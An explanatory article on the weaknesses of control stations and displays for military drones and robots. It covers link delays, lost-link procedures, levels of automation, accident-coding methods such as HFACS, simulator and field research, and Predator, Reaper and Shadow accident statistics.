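# Weaknesses in the human–machine interfaces of unmanned military vehicles and aircraft, and the research on them

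## What is the interface of an unmanned military vehicle, and what makes it vulnerable?

An unmanned vehicle travels without an operator on board. The US National Academies' workshop summary *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) uses the term for vehicles on the ground, in the air, at sea and in space. Military examples range from small tracked robots that a soldier drives with a hand controller to the MQ-9, an armed aircraft that a crew can fly from another continent.

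A person still commands an unmanned vehicle through a human–machine interface, which consists of the displays, controls, alerts and procedures they use to exchange information and commands with it. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) divides this exchange into input, which the operator enters, and output, which shows the operator what the input did. The operator works from a control station, which may be a two-seat cabin full of screens, a laptop or a tablet. A radio or satellite connection, called the data link, carries commands to the vehicle and its data back.

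Unmanned aircraft have crashed more often than manned ones, and specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, partly blame the interface. Much of their published work comes from civil aviation, where regulators want to know how large unmanned aircraft can share the sky with airliners. The aircraft studied are often military types or closely related to them, and commands pass from operator to aircraft in the same way.

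### One command, out and back

A remote pilot might order an aircraft to climb and level off at 5,000 feet. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, by Hobbs, a human factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a case in which a pilot gave this kind of order and the throttle stuck. The pilot learned that something was wrong only when the aircraft was 300 feet too high.

The operator enters an order by hand, using a stick or, in many stations, a keyboard, trackball and pull-down menus. Menus add steps to routine tasks. The pilot of NASA's Ikhana, for example, needs seven steps with a trackball to make the aircraft stand out on a controller's radar screen, while the pilot of a manned aircraft needs one. It is also easy to hit the wrong key or switch. One pilot told Hobbs about hurrying to lower the landing gear and shutting down the engine instead, because the two switches were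 side by side.

The data link adds delay. A command sent through a nearby ground antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, most of it spent on signal processing at either end. The aircraft's data take about as long to come back, so the pilot sees the effect of a command on the screen only after both delays. Hobbs puts the round trip by satellite at a second or more, and the Flight Safety Foundation warns that an aircraft sometimes takes several seconds to respond. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (2006) distinguishes the "internal pilot", who sits in the control station and gets the aircraft's position and attitude from electronic displays, from the "external pilot", who stands outside and steers by sight. The external pilot avoids the return delay, as does a hobbyist flying a model aeroplane, because both watch the aircraft itself.

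The acceptable delay depends on the task. *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (Shively, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015), a paper for the UN's civil aviation body, separates continuous tasks, such as holding the wings level by hand, from discrete ones, such as switching on a landing light. A discrete command can often wait for seconds or even minutes, but a lag of 50 milliseconds can noticeably worsen continuous steering. The pilot corrects, sees no effect yet, corrects again, and then has to undo the excess, so the aircraft swings from side to side of its intended path. With a lag of a second or more, steering by hand becomes extremely difficult. A US military design standard sets a limit of 100 milliseconds between the operator's input and the display of its result, though Shively and colleagues could not tell whether it applies only to steering by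 hand. By Hobbs's figures, even the round trip through a nearby ground antenna takes about twice that long.

The link can also fail outright. Hobbs divides what follows into three stages:

1. The aircraft carries on with the last command it received, while an on-board timer measures the outage. A brief turn towards rising ground becomes dangerous if the link drops before the pilot can send the command to turn back.
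2. When the timer runs out, the aircraft begins a pre-programmed procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set position. The plan goes stale as the aircraft moves, and the pilot may have to update it as often as every ten minutes. One crew found at a change of shift that their aircraft's plan would have taken it through terrain.
3. The link returns and the pilot resumes control. Anything the pilot did to the controls in the meantime must not now jolt the aircraft.

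Operators adapt to this machinery in ways its designers may not expect. One pilot's aircraft kept turning for home after short dropouts and burning fuel, so the pilot set the timer to just short of the length of the whole mission. This prevented the interruptions but removed most of the protection. Shively and colleagues point out that the uplink may also fail while the downlink survives, so that the pilot can watch the aircraft but not command it. Command can also be lost during a handover between control stations. In some systems the first station shuts off its command link before the second opens its own, and nobody can send the aircraft commands for several seconds or longer.

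Last, the operator has to interpret the aircraft's data on the display. Some stations show pitch and roll as digits, and pilots told Hobbs that they wrote the numbers down to see the trend. Camera images can also mislead. In *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs presents 90 incidents that 23 remote pilots described in focus groups. One pilot used the aircraft's movable camera during landings. When a colleague swung the camera, the aircraft appeared to be turning, and the pilot had to concentrate to avoid correcting the apparent turn.

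### What the operator cannot sense

In the level-off case, the pilot explained, "We don't hear or feel anything." A pilot on board would have heard the engine and felt whether the aircraft was levelling off, but the remote pilot had to rely on an altitude reading that arrived late.

In *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Williams (2008) listed the sensory cues that remote pilots lack, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The pilot typically cannot hear the engine, feel turbulence or the force of the air on the controls, or see out of the aircraft except through a camera. The camera's field of view may be so narrow that pilots compare it to looking through a soda straw. Operators of ground robots face the same difficulty. In *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007) warn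 that distance from the scene can weaken an operator's understanding of it and so harm the mission.

Moving all information onto screens does more harm than the loss of other sensory cues alone, because people see fine detail only in the centre of vision, an area about one degree across. Williams cites a 1973 experiment in which observers had a 100% chance of detecting an airliner five miles away when they looked straight at it, but a less than 20% chance when its image lay ten degrees off centre. Operators can notice sound and vibration wherever they are looking, but they must look directly at a number on a screen to read it, and they cannot read the others at the same time.

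The senses also support one another. People see a faint flickering light better when a sound accompanies it, and Williams infers from such laboratory work that a similar effect probably helps pilots on board diagnose trouble quickly. Remote pilots lose these cues. Williams later added sound to a simulated control station, and *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (2012) reports that it improved responses to engine failures. However, Darby headed a summary of the experiment in *Sensational Development* (2012) with a warning that more sensory information may not improve pilots' performance.

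### Steering and supervising

Link delays and dropouts largely determine how people control these aircraft. Under manual control, the operator steers the vehicle continuously. An aircraft that depended on this would be hard to fly by satellite and could not survive a broken link, so virtually all large unmanned aircraft carry enough automation to fly themselves from moment to moment. Under this supervisory control, the operator sets goals, such as leveling off at 5,000 feet, and monitors the aircraft while a computer steers it.

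The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes supervisory control as work that combines very high responsibility with very little to do. In a talk included in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings reported a small experiment in which supervisory control helped under normal conditions. In a simulated accident it slowed people down, though they did no worse than under manual control.

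Between full manual control and full automation lie many possible divisions of labour. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, arranged them in ten levels. At level one the human does all the deciding. Three of the higher levels show what changes on the way up, if one imagines an aircraft with a storm on its route:

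- **Level five:** the computer chooses a detour and flies it if the operator approves.
- **Level six:** the computer chooses a detour and announces it in time for the operator to stop it. If the operator does nothing, the aircraft turns.
- **Level ten:** the computer decides whether to make a detour, makes it, and decides whether to tell the operator at all.

In military debate, a human is "in the loop" if he must approve each action, "on the loop" if he can watch and override, and "out of the loop" if he does neither. In the storm example, these correspond to levels five, six and ten. (Engineers also use "in the loop" in a different sense, for a pilot who steers by hand.) Being on the loop is the most fragile position because it depends on the whole command path. The warning has to appear on the display, the operator has to notice and understand it, and the veto has to reach the vehicle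 before the action begins. If the uplink fails, an operator who was on the loop is out of it, regardless of the mission rules.

Cummings warned the same workshop against taking the numbered levels too literally. When her students hear that there is a level five, they want to design a level-five machine, but a real vehicle has different levels for different functions and phases of flight. An aircraft may stabilise itself without human involvement, follow a route under occasional supervision, and lower its landing gear only when the pilot selects it. Calling a whole vehicle "autonomous" therefore does not specify which decisions its operator still makes.

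For those decisions the operator needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels. Puscas illustrates them with a tactical commander, but they also apply to the stuck throttle. The pilot must perceive the altitude reading, understand that it is above the height he ordered, and anticipate where the aircraft will soon be if it keeps climbing. Each level can fail separately. For example, a pilot may read "5,300" correctly but not understand that the aircraft is too high, because he thinks the link has delayed the reading and it is out of date.

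Workload, the demand that tasks place on an operator's attention and time, limits how much of this a person can keep up. Writing down pitch and roll by hand adds to the workload. Automation that lowers workload sometimes also lowers situation awareness, but not always. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, participants whose computer chose among the options had lower workload and higher situation awareness, but only slightly better overall performance. When human and computer drew up the options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. The effects of automation therefore depend on which part of the task the computer takes over, as well as how much of it.

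### What counts as an interface vulnerability

An interface vulnerability is a property of the interface that allows ordinary operator behaviour to lead to loss, whether by accident or by an adversary's design. Ordinary behaviour is what trained, reasonably attentive people do when they also have other tasks.

The throttle stuck because of a mechanical fault, and no display could have freed it, but the interface also gave the pilot no sign of the fault until the aircraft had overshot. A practical way to separate the two problems is to imagine changing only the display, control, alert or procedure, with the same machine and the same person. If the change would have given the operator a fair chance to prevent the loss, the interface contributed to it. This definition excludes software flaws that the operator never encounters, such as an error in the engine's control code that cuts off the fuel.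 If the error instead makes the fuel gauge read full, the operator sees the false reading and acts on it, so it counts as an interface weakness.

Lack of skill can be hard to distinguish from a weakness in the interface. Mistakes by someone who never learned the controls reveal little about the design, but when trained operators keep making the same mistake, the equipment may be at fault. Researchers in the 1940s asked pilots to recall their errors and found that many reflected poor cockpit design. Hobbs notes that this finding led to the standard cockpit layouts of modern aircraft. Hindsight can also make it too easy to blame the interface, because one can imagine an alert that would have prevented almost any loss. But every extra alert takes attention from something else. Showing that a weakness is real requires evidence of how trained operators generally behave, which a single crash rarely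 provides.

An invented example illustrates the definition. A crew is flying a small reconnaissance aircraft along a valley. The aircraft reports its position every second, and a map shows it as a green arrow. If the reports stop, the software keeps the arrow moving at the last known speed and heading, in the same green, so that brief dropouts do not make it jump. Interference from a friendly radio blocks the reports for forty seconds, while commands still get through. A headwind slows the aircraft, so the arrow on the map clears a ridge that the aircraft has not yet reached. The operator sees open ground ahead and orders a descent, and the aircraft flies into the slope.

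Now suppose an adversary who has learned how the arrow behaves deliberately causes the same interruption at the same ridge. The operator sees the same map, gives the same order and loses the aircraft in the same way. In both cases, no part broke, the software did what its designers intended, and the operator followed their training. The same interface vulnerability contributed to both losses, since an arrow that turned grey when the reports stopped would have given the operator a fair chance to avoid them.

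The accident happens only if an interruption, a headwind and a descent coincide, which might take years. But an adversary can wait for the wind and choose the ridge, so a clean accident record is weak evidence that the map is safe against attack. Turning the arrow grey would warn the operator that position reports had stopped, but the arrow would stay green if an adversary falsified the reports instead.

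## Who has studied these interfaces, and by what methods?

Research on how equipment misleads trained operators began with aircraft cockpits. In July 1945 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Walter Grether arrived at Wright Field, a US Army Air Forces base in Ohio, to form a psychology branch in its Aero Medical Laboratory. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) traces the branch forward to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which is on the same base and now also works on unmanned vehicles.

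Fitts and a colleague, Richard Jones, collected 460 accounts of mistakes with aircraft controls and 270 of mistakes with instruments. For the instrument study, published as the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), they asked pilots to describe an error they had made or watched someone make. They kept the accounts anonymous and excluded hearsay. In 36 cases, a pilot had misread a multi-pointer altimeter by 1,000 feet. In another 47, a pilot had read an instrument backwards, for instance mistaking a left bank for a right one, so the correction made the problem worse. Pilots at every level of experience made such mistakes, and Fitts and Jones concluded that better design should eliminate most of them.

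Fitts and Jones relied on recollections, which can show what kinds of mistake people make but not how often they make them, and nobody had yet flown with the redesigned instruments. They therefore proposed experiments, for example on whether the pointers of all instruments should follow one rule about direction of movement. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) later applied their questions to cars and computers. Their categories of control error applied better there than their categories of instrument error, so there is some reason to expect the same mistakes with levers and switches in drone control stations.

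A separate line of research began with mechanical arms for places people could not enter. At MIT in the 1960s, the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied people operating such an arm over a delayed link. Their subjects moved the arm a little, stopped, and waited to see the result. This was safe but slow, so Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control instead. The same research led to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation.

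In 1979 the US Army made the earliest known attempt to list the skills needed to fly aircraft remotely, according to *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review from the University of New South Wales in Canberra. Research grew from the 1990s onwards, once US forces were flying and crashing unmanned aircraft in large numbers.

### What each group wanted to know

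The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted control stations that let a crew do more with less effort. The Army's laboratories studied both accidents and soldiers who drive ground robots. Chen, Haas and Barnes's review is about these soldiers.

The Federal Aviation Administration's interest in shared airspace shaped the work of its aeromedical institute in Oklahoma City, including Williams's research on missing sensory cues. NASA had the same interest and returned to Fitts and Jones's method. Because there was almost no incident data on the human factors of unmanned aircraft, Hobbs ran focus groups in which pilots recalled incidents that had exposed a flaw in the system or in which a person had saved the mission.

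Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, founded the Humans and Automation Laboratory at MIT and later moved her work to Duke University. Her group has mainly studied how many vehicles one person can supervise and which decisions to leave to the computer.

In 2001, the British government split its defence research agency into QinetiQ, now a private contractor, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which stayed in the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ explored how a fighter pilot might direct several unmanned aircraft from the cockpit, and Dstl advises the ministry on what to buy and how to use it. Cranfield University has searched published studies for design guidance. Canada's defence research agency commissioned a survey of 53 sources by Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012), *Human – Robot Interaction Literature Review*, to help decide what a planned laboratory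 in Toronto should investigate.

A NATO task group brought several of these efforts together. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, list its members as Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group addressed delay, narrow views and broken communication links, as well as operators' excessive trust in automation. Its stated purpose was to use unmanned vehicles to multiply a force's strength, partly by changing the ratio of operators to vehicles.

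### Coding accident reports

Most accident studies in this field use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, describe how they built it from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from other services and civil agencies. They started from the psychologist James Reason's picture of an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason had not defined the holes. HFACS lists them at four levels:

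1. Unsafe acts are what the operator did wrong. They include errors, such as skipping an item on a checklist, and violations, which are deliberate breaches of the rules.
2. Preconditions are the circumstances that made the act likely, such as fatigue, bad weather or poor teamwork. The Department of Defense's 2005 version also has a heading here for the technological environment, which covers displays, warnings and controls.
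3. Unsafe supervision includes a commander's decision to send two inexperienced pilots into bad weather at night.
4. Organisational influences include budget cuts that reduce training. In the Department's version they also include the purchase of badly designed equipment.

A coder can therefore record the same interface weakness as a poor display, as a decision to buy that display, or only as an operator's mistake in using it. If the coder records only the mistake, the statistics will not include the display's role.

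On 17 May 2011 an MQ-1B Predator was returning to Djibouti at night with an oil leak. Low cloud and humidity blinded its infrared cameras, and an error in its navigation system put the commanded glide path about 420 feet too low. The pilot broke off the approach some 20 feet above the ground, too late to save the aircraft. Oncu and Yildiz (2014), two Turkish officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, coded the investigators' findings before looking at the official codes, in *An analysis of human causal factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) accidents*. The table compares their codes with the official ones for seven of the nine findings.

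| Finding | HFACS level (official code) | Official code | Code by Oncu and Yildiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot last mentioned altitude over five minutes before impact | Unsafe act | Breakdown in visual scan | Procedural error; crew failed to cross-check |
| Sensor operator recalibrated the camera at low altitude, losing the picture for up to 40 seconds | Unsafe act | Wrong task given priority | Same, plus poor decision |
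| Cloud and humidity obscured the view | Precondition | Vision restricted by weather | Same |
| Pilot concentrated on course and glide path and neglected altitude | Precondition | Channelled attention | Same, plus wrong task given priority |
| Training unit taught an incorrect height for abandoning a landing | Supervision | Local training | Same, plus inadequate leadership |
| Air traffic controllers had given wrong altimeter settings | Organisation | Poor information support | Same |
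| Pilot believed that three altitude sources agreed, when they differed by hundreds of feet | None | None | Pilot saw what he expected |

The last finding bears most directly on the interface. The main flight display showed only one of the three sources, though the pilot could compare all three on a display below his line of sight. The official coders assigned no human factor to this finding. Oncu and Yildiz considered faulty equipment design but chose the pilot's expectations instead. The Department's list includes a code for problems with instruments and warnings, but neither the official coders nor Oncu and Yildiz used it, so a count of the codes from this crash would include nothing about the display.

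Coding can also widen an inquiry. After a Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006, the National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use a checklist when switching consoles, as AeroSafety World (2007) reported. The Board also cited the absence of an instructor. Carrigan, Long and colleagues in Cummings's laboratory then coded the accident in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*. They took the facts from the Board's account, but because their coding scheme had four levels to fill, they gave more weight to the lack of simulator training, confusion over who had authority to approve a pilot, and the manufacturer's inadequate analysis of how the system might fail. They had no new evidence about the crash, but their coding identified more people who might prevent another.

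Specialists disagree about whether different coders reach the same result. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, two of whom invented the system, reviewed 14 papers and found acceptable agreement in most. In a 2017 letter, Burnham, of the Air Force Safety Center, counted only three studies that had specifically tested agreement, two of which had found HFACS unreliable. He added that this unreliability had led the Air Force to stop using the Department's version for its less severe ground mishaps in October 2015. The two sets of Djibouti codes suggest a middle position, since they mostly overlap but one pair of coders identified more causes than the other.

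Even perfect agreement would not solve a larger problem, that accident files contain only accidents. If half of all crashes involve a confusing menu, the menu may be dangerous, or crews may just use it often. To tell which, a researcher needs data on flights that ended safely. Comparing fleets can help a little. The 2026 Canberra review describes a study by Taranto of 88 accidents to two types of aircraft that share a control station. The human causes did not differ between the types, and Taranto suggested that the station mattered more than the aircraft. But both types also belonged to the same air force, with the same training and shift patterns, so a fleet flown from a different station would have been a better comparison.

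HFACS also leaves out failures with no immediate human cause. The Canberra review describes work by Jackson and colleagues, who used a rival method, AcciMap, a diagram that connects causes up to the level of regulators and government. In 14 Australian investigations, they found that equipment failure was the dominant factor.

Outsiders rarely see the complete file on an accident. The US Air Force runs a safety investigation, whose testimony it keeps confidential so that witnesses speak freely, and a legal investigation, whose report it can publish. The frankest remarks about a display may be in the confidential testimony. Oncu and Yildiz were serving officers studying at a US Navy school, but even they had to base their statistics on the Naval Safety Center's coded summaries of 68 events, 46 of which were hazards rather than accidents.

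### Simulator experiments

To find out whether a display causes mistakes, researchers have to change the display and keep everything else the same. Suppose they wanted to test the map from the invented valley flight, where the arrow stayed green after position reports stopped. They would randomly assign participants to the green arrow or to one that turns grey, give both groups the same route and interruption, and count how many in each group order the fatal descent. Random assignment spreads skill and caution evenly between the groups, apart from chance, so a large enough difference must come from the arrow. Accident files cannot provide this kind of controlled comparison, which Waterson, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, treat as the defining feature of a laboratory experiment.

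Vehicle losses are too rare and too crude a measure for most experiments. Researchers usually measure situation awareness, workload and task performance, according to Bray-Miners and colleagues. They may freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask participants where each vehicle is, or have them rate their own effort on a questionnaire. In the studies that the Canadian survey covers, adding vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but had inconsistent effects on performance. Evidence that operators find a display less tiring therefore does not show that it prevents aircraft losses.

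Participants are often students or other volunteers, because trained crews are scarce and busy. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators carried out a simulated search for missing people, then reported in a questionnaire whether they had ever flown a real drone. How much inexperience matters depends on the task. In an experiment by McKinley and colleagues, summarised in the Canberra review, ten experienced pilots landed a simulated drone no better than ten video-game players, and the players did better at responding quickly to several threats. Novices may be fair substitutes for trained crews in tasks that need hand–eye coordination or a fast reaction. They are less convincing when the task depends on knowing what a normal mission looks like, or on having sat through hundreds of uneventful hours.

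The automation in these experiments usually follows a script too. The experimenter decides how often an automated target detector will be right, say four times in five, and when it will be wrong. This makes the results easy to compare, but it means that someone foresaw every failure. Draper and colleagues warn that real decision aids are brittle because their designers fix the rules early and the software cannot cope with circumstances that nobody anticipated. Scripted failures also have to happen often enough to be studied in an afternoon, and participants who have just seen one will look out for the next. Experiments may therefore overstate how alert a crew would be to its first failure in months.

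### Trials with soldiers

A field trial includes the real vehicle, the noise and the trained crew. In 2020, a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out armed robotic vehicles that soldiers commanded from inside modified armoured vehicles. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) recorded the gunnery scores of four robot crews, gave the soldiers questionnaires, and analysed what crew members said to one another. Three crews scored at least 600 of a possible 700 points over seven engagements, and the least experienced crew scored 299.

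Soldiers who drove the robots rated their trustworthiness at an average of 1.57 out of 7, and many did by hand what the vehicle could have done for them. Simulator studies would have had trouble predicting this, because laboratory volunteers generally use the automation being tested. Gunners also gave the self-driving function low ratings although they never used it, so Brewer and colleagues wondered whether they had picked up distrust from the driver beside them.

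The trial could not establish why trust was low. The equipment was new and had technical faults, its displays caused problems, and for safety reasons the vehicles' speed was limited when they drove themselves. The same few people experienced all of this at once, and there was no second group using a better interface. Distrust may even have been the right response to a machine that kept failing. Waterson and colleagues class field experiments as quasi-experiments, in which researchers observe the effect of a change without assigning people to conditions at random. With four crews, randomisation would have achieved little. Such a trial can show whether soldiers can and will use the equipment at all, and reveal problems its designers had not anticipated.

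### Sponsors, languages and missing wars

Armed forces pay for much of this research and also buy the vehicles. In 2010, for example, the Canadian agency published a study of drone control explicitly to support a Canadian Forces project to acquire surveillance aircraft. The published work shows little sign that sponsors routinely suppress bad results. The unfavorable Fort Carson figures, for instance, came from the US Army's own laboratory. However, outsiders cannot tell how many results go unpublished.

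Sponsors' influence is easier to see in the choice of questions. The NATO group and the Canadian survey both started from the goal of having one person control several vehicles. Researchers with that goal will look for interfaces that make it possible, and have less reason to ask whether a second operator would cost less than the aircraft lost without one. Some university research has no military customer. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a decision aid linked to an eye tracker in a simulated drone system at Texas A&M University, and report no specific grant for the work.

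The institutions and methods of this tradition are more Anglo-American than the machines. Two aircraft in the early US accident records, the Pioneer and the Hunter, were largely Israeli designs. Tal Oron-Gilad and her colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have studied displays for drone operators and for soldiers on foot, partly with US Army researchers. Researchers outside the US have also taken up HFACS, an American method. Oncu and Yildiz wanted the Turkish forces to adopt it, and the Canberra review includes German and Chinese studies that use it. The German study, of 33 military accidents, found more technical failures and fewer human ones than a parallel study of crewed aircraft, so the proportions found in American accidents may not hold elsewhere.

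Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) limited the Cranfield review, *Human Factor Analysis in Robotic and Autonomous Systems for Military Applications*, to studies in English that they could access. Of the 38 studies they included, 22 concerned aircraft and five concerned ground vehicles. They reported finding no paper on people's part in operating maritime vehicles, although navies were already using such vehicles. *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) has since begun to fill this gap. It recommends modelling controls on those of cars and aircraft and clearly marking which mode the vessel is in, advice consistent with Fitts's earlier work.

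Interfaces are a small part of drone research. The Canberra review found 97,186 publications on drones since 2000, of which only 959, less than 1%, also matched "human factors". The true share is probably higher, because a paper on workload or displays may not use that phrase. Another recent review, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), discusses an approach to how operators come to suspect a cyberattack on a ground vehicle, and says the approach still needs to be adapted to complex military environments.

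Published evidence is thinnest on combat. The older military studies mostly concern large fixed-wing aircraft with crews of several people, and according to the Canberra review, their findings may not apply to civilian pilots who fly small rotorcraft alone. They may not apply to today's soldiers either, since Ukraine and Russia have used enormous numbers of small drones since 2022, many of them flown by one person through video goggles under heavy jamming. Whatever the two armies have learned about their operators' mistakes is probably mostly in military files, or in Ukrainian and Russian, where a search like Cranfield's would not find it.

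## What do accident records show about controls and displays?

American analysts writing between 2003 and 2013 attributed anywhere from 2% to 79% of unmanned aircraft accidents to human causes. Several of them studied the same aircraft, so much of the spread comes from how they counted.

Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, treated each aircraft type separately. He requested records from the safety centres of the US Army, Navy and Air Force and sorted the accidents into the broad categories of human factors, maintenance, aircraft and unknown cause. An accident could fall into more than one category. For example, if a part broke and the display did not properly show the failure to the crew, he counted it under both aircraft and human factors.

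Later studies used other sets of accidents. Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force physician, and two colleagues covered ten years of mishaps in all three services. "Mishap" is the US military's term for an accident, graded by cost and injury, with Class A the most severe. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) covered the Air Force's MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, also called the Predator B. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021) gave more recent figures for the Army's Shadow and for the Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025) is an Australian count for civil aircraft.

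| Aircraft | Source | Period | Accidents | With human factors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | Williams | 1989–2004 | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| Shadow (Army) | Williams | to 2004 | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | Williams | 1986–2002 | 239 | 68 | 28% |
| Predator (Air Force) | Williams | 1999–2003 | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| All three services | Tvaryanas and colleagues | ten years | 221 | 133 | 60% |
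| Predator and Reaper | Taranto | 2006–2011 | 149 | 88 | 59% |
| Shadow | Koch | 2019–2021 | not given | not given | 40% |
| Gray Eagle | Koch | five years to 2021 | not given | not given | 41% |
| Australian civil aircraft | *Identifying Human Factor Causes* | 2008–2019 | 290 | 100 | 34% |

In most rows, the share includes every accident that someone's action or a poor interface contributed to. Many of these accidents also had other causes, and in many the controls and displays worked well enough.

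### Why the shares differ

Part of the difference comes from how the aircraft take off and land. The Hunter and the Pioneer needed an external pilot beside the runway for both. Moving the stick to the right sends the aircraft to the pilot's right when it is flying away, but to the pilot's left when it is coming back to land. Landing errors accounted for 7 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents and 46 of the Pioneer's 68. The Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically, so it had no external pilot. Human factors contributed to only 5 of its 24 accidents, but the automatic landing system failed in 6.

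The services' accident records also differed in coverage and detail. The Air Force released only its Class A mishaps, which then meant at least $1 million of damage, a death or a permanent total disability. A Predator cost $2.4 million, so losing one always qualified. A Shadow cost only $325,000, and the Army's records included much smaller accidents. The Army and the Navy had until recently classed these machines as vehicles and investigated their accidents as such, so many of Williams's entries were a single sentence long. An investigator writing one sentence about a lost Pioneer might report only that the engine stopped. An Air Force board with months to investigate could ask why nobody had noticed in time, and would be more likely to find a human cause.

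The rules for classifying errors matter as much. Williams classed mechanics' mistakes as maintenance rather than human factors. Taranto counted every mishap to which investigators had given a human-error code, and 33 of his 69 Predator cases belonged to logistics and maintenance. Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007) collected other conflicting figures in *Birds of Prey*. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had attributed 17% of mishaps to human error. A reliability study for the Secretary of Defense gave 16% for the Predator and 2% for the Predator B, but the Predator figure, at least, was a share of system failures rather than mishaps. Most part failures never lead to an accident, so human error makes up a smaller share of failures than of crashes.

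The share of mishaps attributed to operators also depends on the period studied. Nullmeyer and colleagues reviewed the Predator's first 30 Class A mishaps in Air Force service. Of the 15 up to 2003, the Safety Center attributed nine to equipment and six to operators. Of the 15 from 2004 to 2006, it attributed one to equipment, two to maintenance staff and 12 to operators, so the operators' share doubled from 40% to 80%.

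The rising share of mishaps involving operator error is poor evidence that crews were becoming less skilled, because they were also flying far more. Flying hours grew from under 3,000 in 1997 to almost 60,000 in 2006, and the overall rate of Class A mishaps fell from 23 per 100,000 hours in the early period to just under 11 in the later one. Each period had 15 mishaps, which at those rates implies about 65,000 flying hours in the first and about 137,000 in the second. Operator-error mishaps rose from six to 12, but the rate was roughly nine per 100,000 hours in both periods. Crews were crashing about as often per hour as before, while the machinery had become far more reliable. With such small numbers, the two operator-error rates could still differ somewhat.

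The Army's Shadow may be different. Koch reports that human error accounted for 17% of its mishaps in the three years before 2019 and 40% in the three years after, while the rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled. Annual flying hours fell by about 60% between 2017 and 2021, and crews' lack of practice might explain part of the rise, although Koch himself stresses poor supervision.

The Australian figure comes mostly from pilots' own reports, as investigators had examined only 10 of the 290 occurrences. One researcher coded them all and counted those in which human factors were a leading cause. He found slips of skill, poor depth perception and difficult physical surroundings, but no case that involved supervision or the organisation. Organisational causes may be rarer among civil drone pilots, who often work alone or for small firms. But pilots are also unlikely to discuss matters such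 as a company's purchasing policy in a short accident report. The study offers little evidence either way about control stations, since self-reports seldom describe them in enough detail.

### Why some analysts put machines first

Williams concluded that electrical and mechanical failure mattered at least as much as human error for most of the aircraft. Such failures contributed to 156 of the Pioneer's 239 accidents. The main reason was that manufacturers kept prices down by spending less on backup systems and components, using wooden propellers, and taking less care to seal the aircraft against water. The aircraft's small size made matters worse, because a tenth of an inch of ice on a Pioneer's wings has the effect of an inch on a Boeing 747's.

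According to Koch, equipment failure still caused most of the Army's unmanned aircraft mishaps in 2021, and it was also the largest cause in Australia. Sometimes the crew can do little about such failures. In June 2021 an MQ-9 was accelerating for take-off from a base in the Middle East or Central Asia when the link that carried its data to the crew failed. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, reports that the pilot had just been correcting a drift to the left. The drift continued uncorrected, and the aircraft crashed before it left the ground.

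Crewed aviation went through the same change as the Predator, but more slowly. In its first decades, mechanical trouble caused about 80% of accidents. As aircraft improved, human factors came to account for 60–80%. Nullmeyer and colleagues found that the Predator's early accident rates were close to those of the F-16 fighter when it was new. High accident rates among new unmanned aircraft are therefore weak evidence that flying from the ground is especially dangerous. However, the Predator's rate in 2004–2006 was more than five times that of the Air Force as a whole.

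Some accidents have both human and machine causes. Of the six early Predator mishaps attributed to operators, four had an interface problem among their causes. Equipment factors of some kind helped cause 13 of the first 15 mishaps. An analyst who assigns each accident a single cause must classify mixed cases as either human or machine, and the percentages will depend on that choice.

### How often the interface contributed

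Analyses of Predator and Reaper accidents come closer to isolating the role of controls and displays than the figures given so far. Williams cites an earlier review in which Tvaryanas found that reports on 89% of Predator accidents discussed interface problems, and that these problems were causal in 44% of those accidents. Nullmeyer and colleagues found that interface problems were a causal or major contributing factor in almost half of the mishaps from 2004 to 2006.

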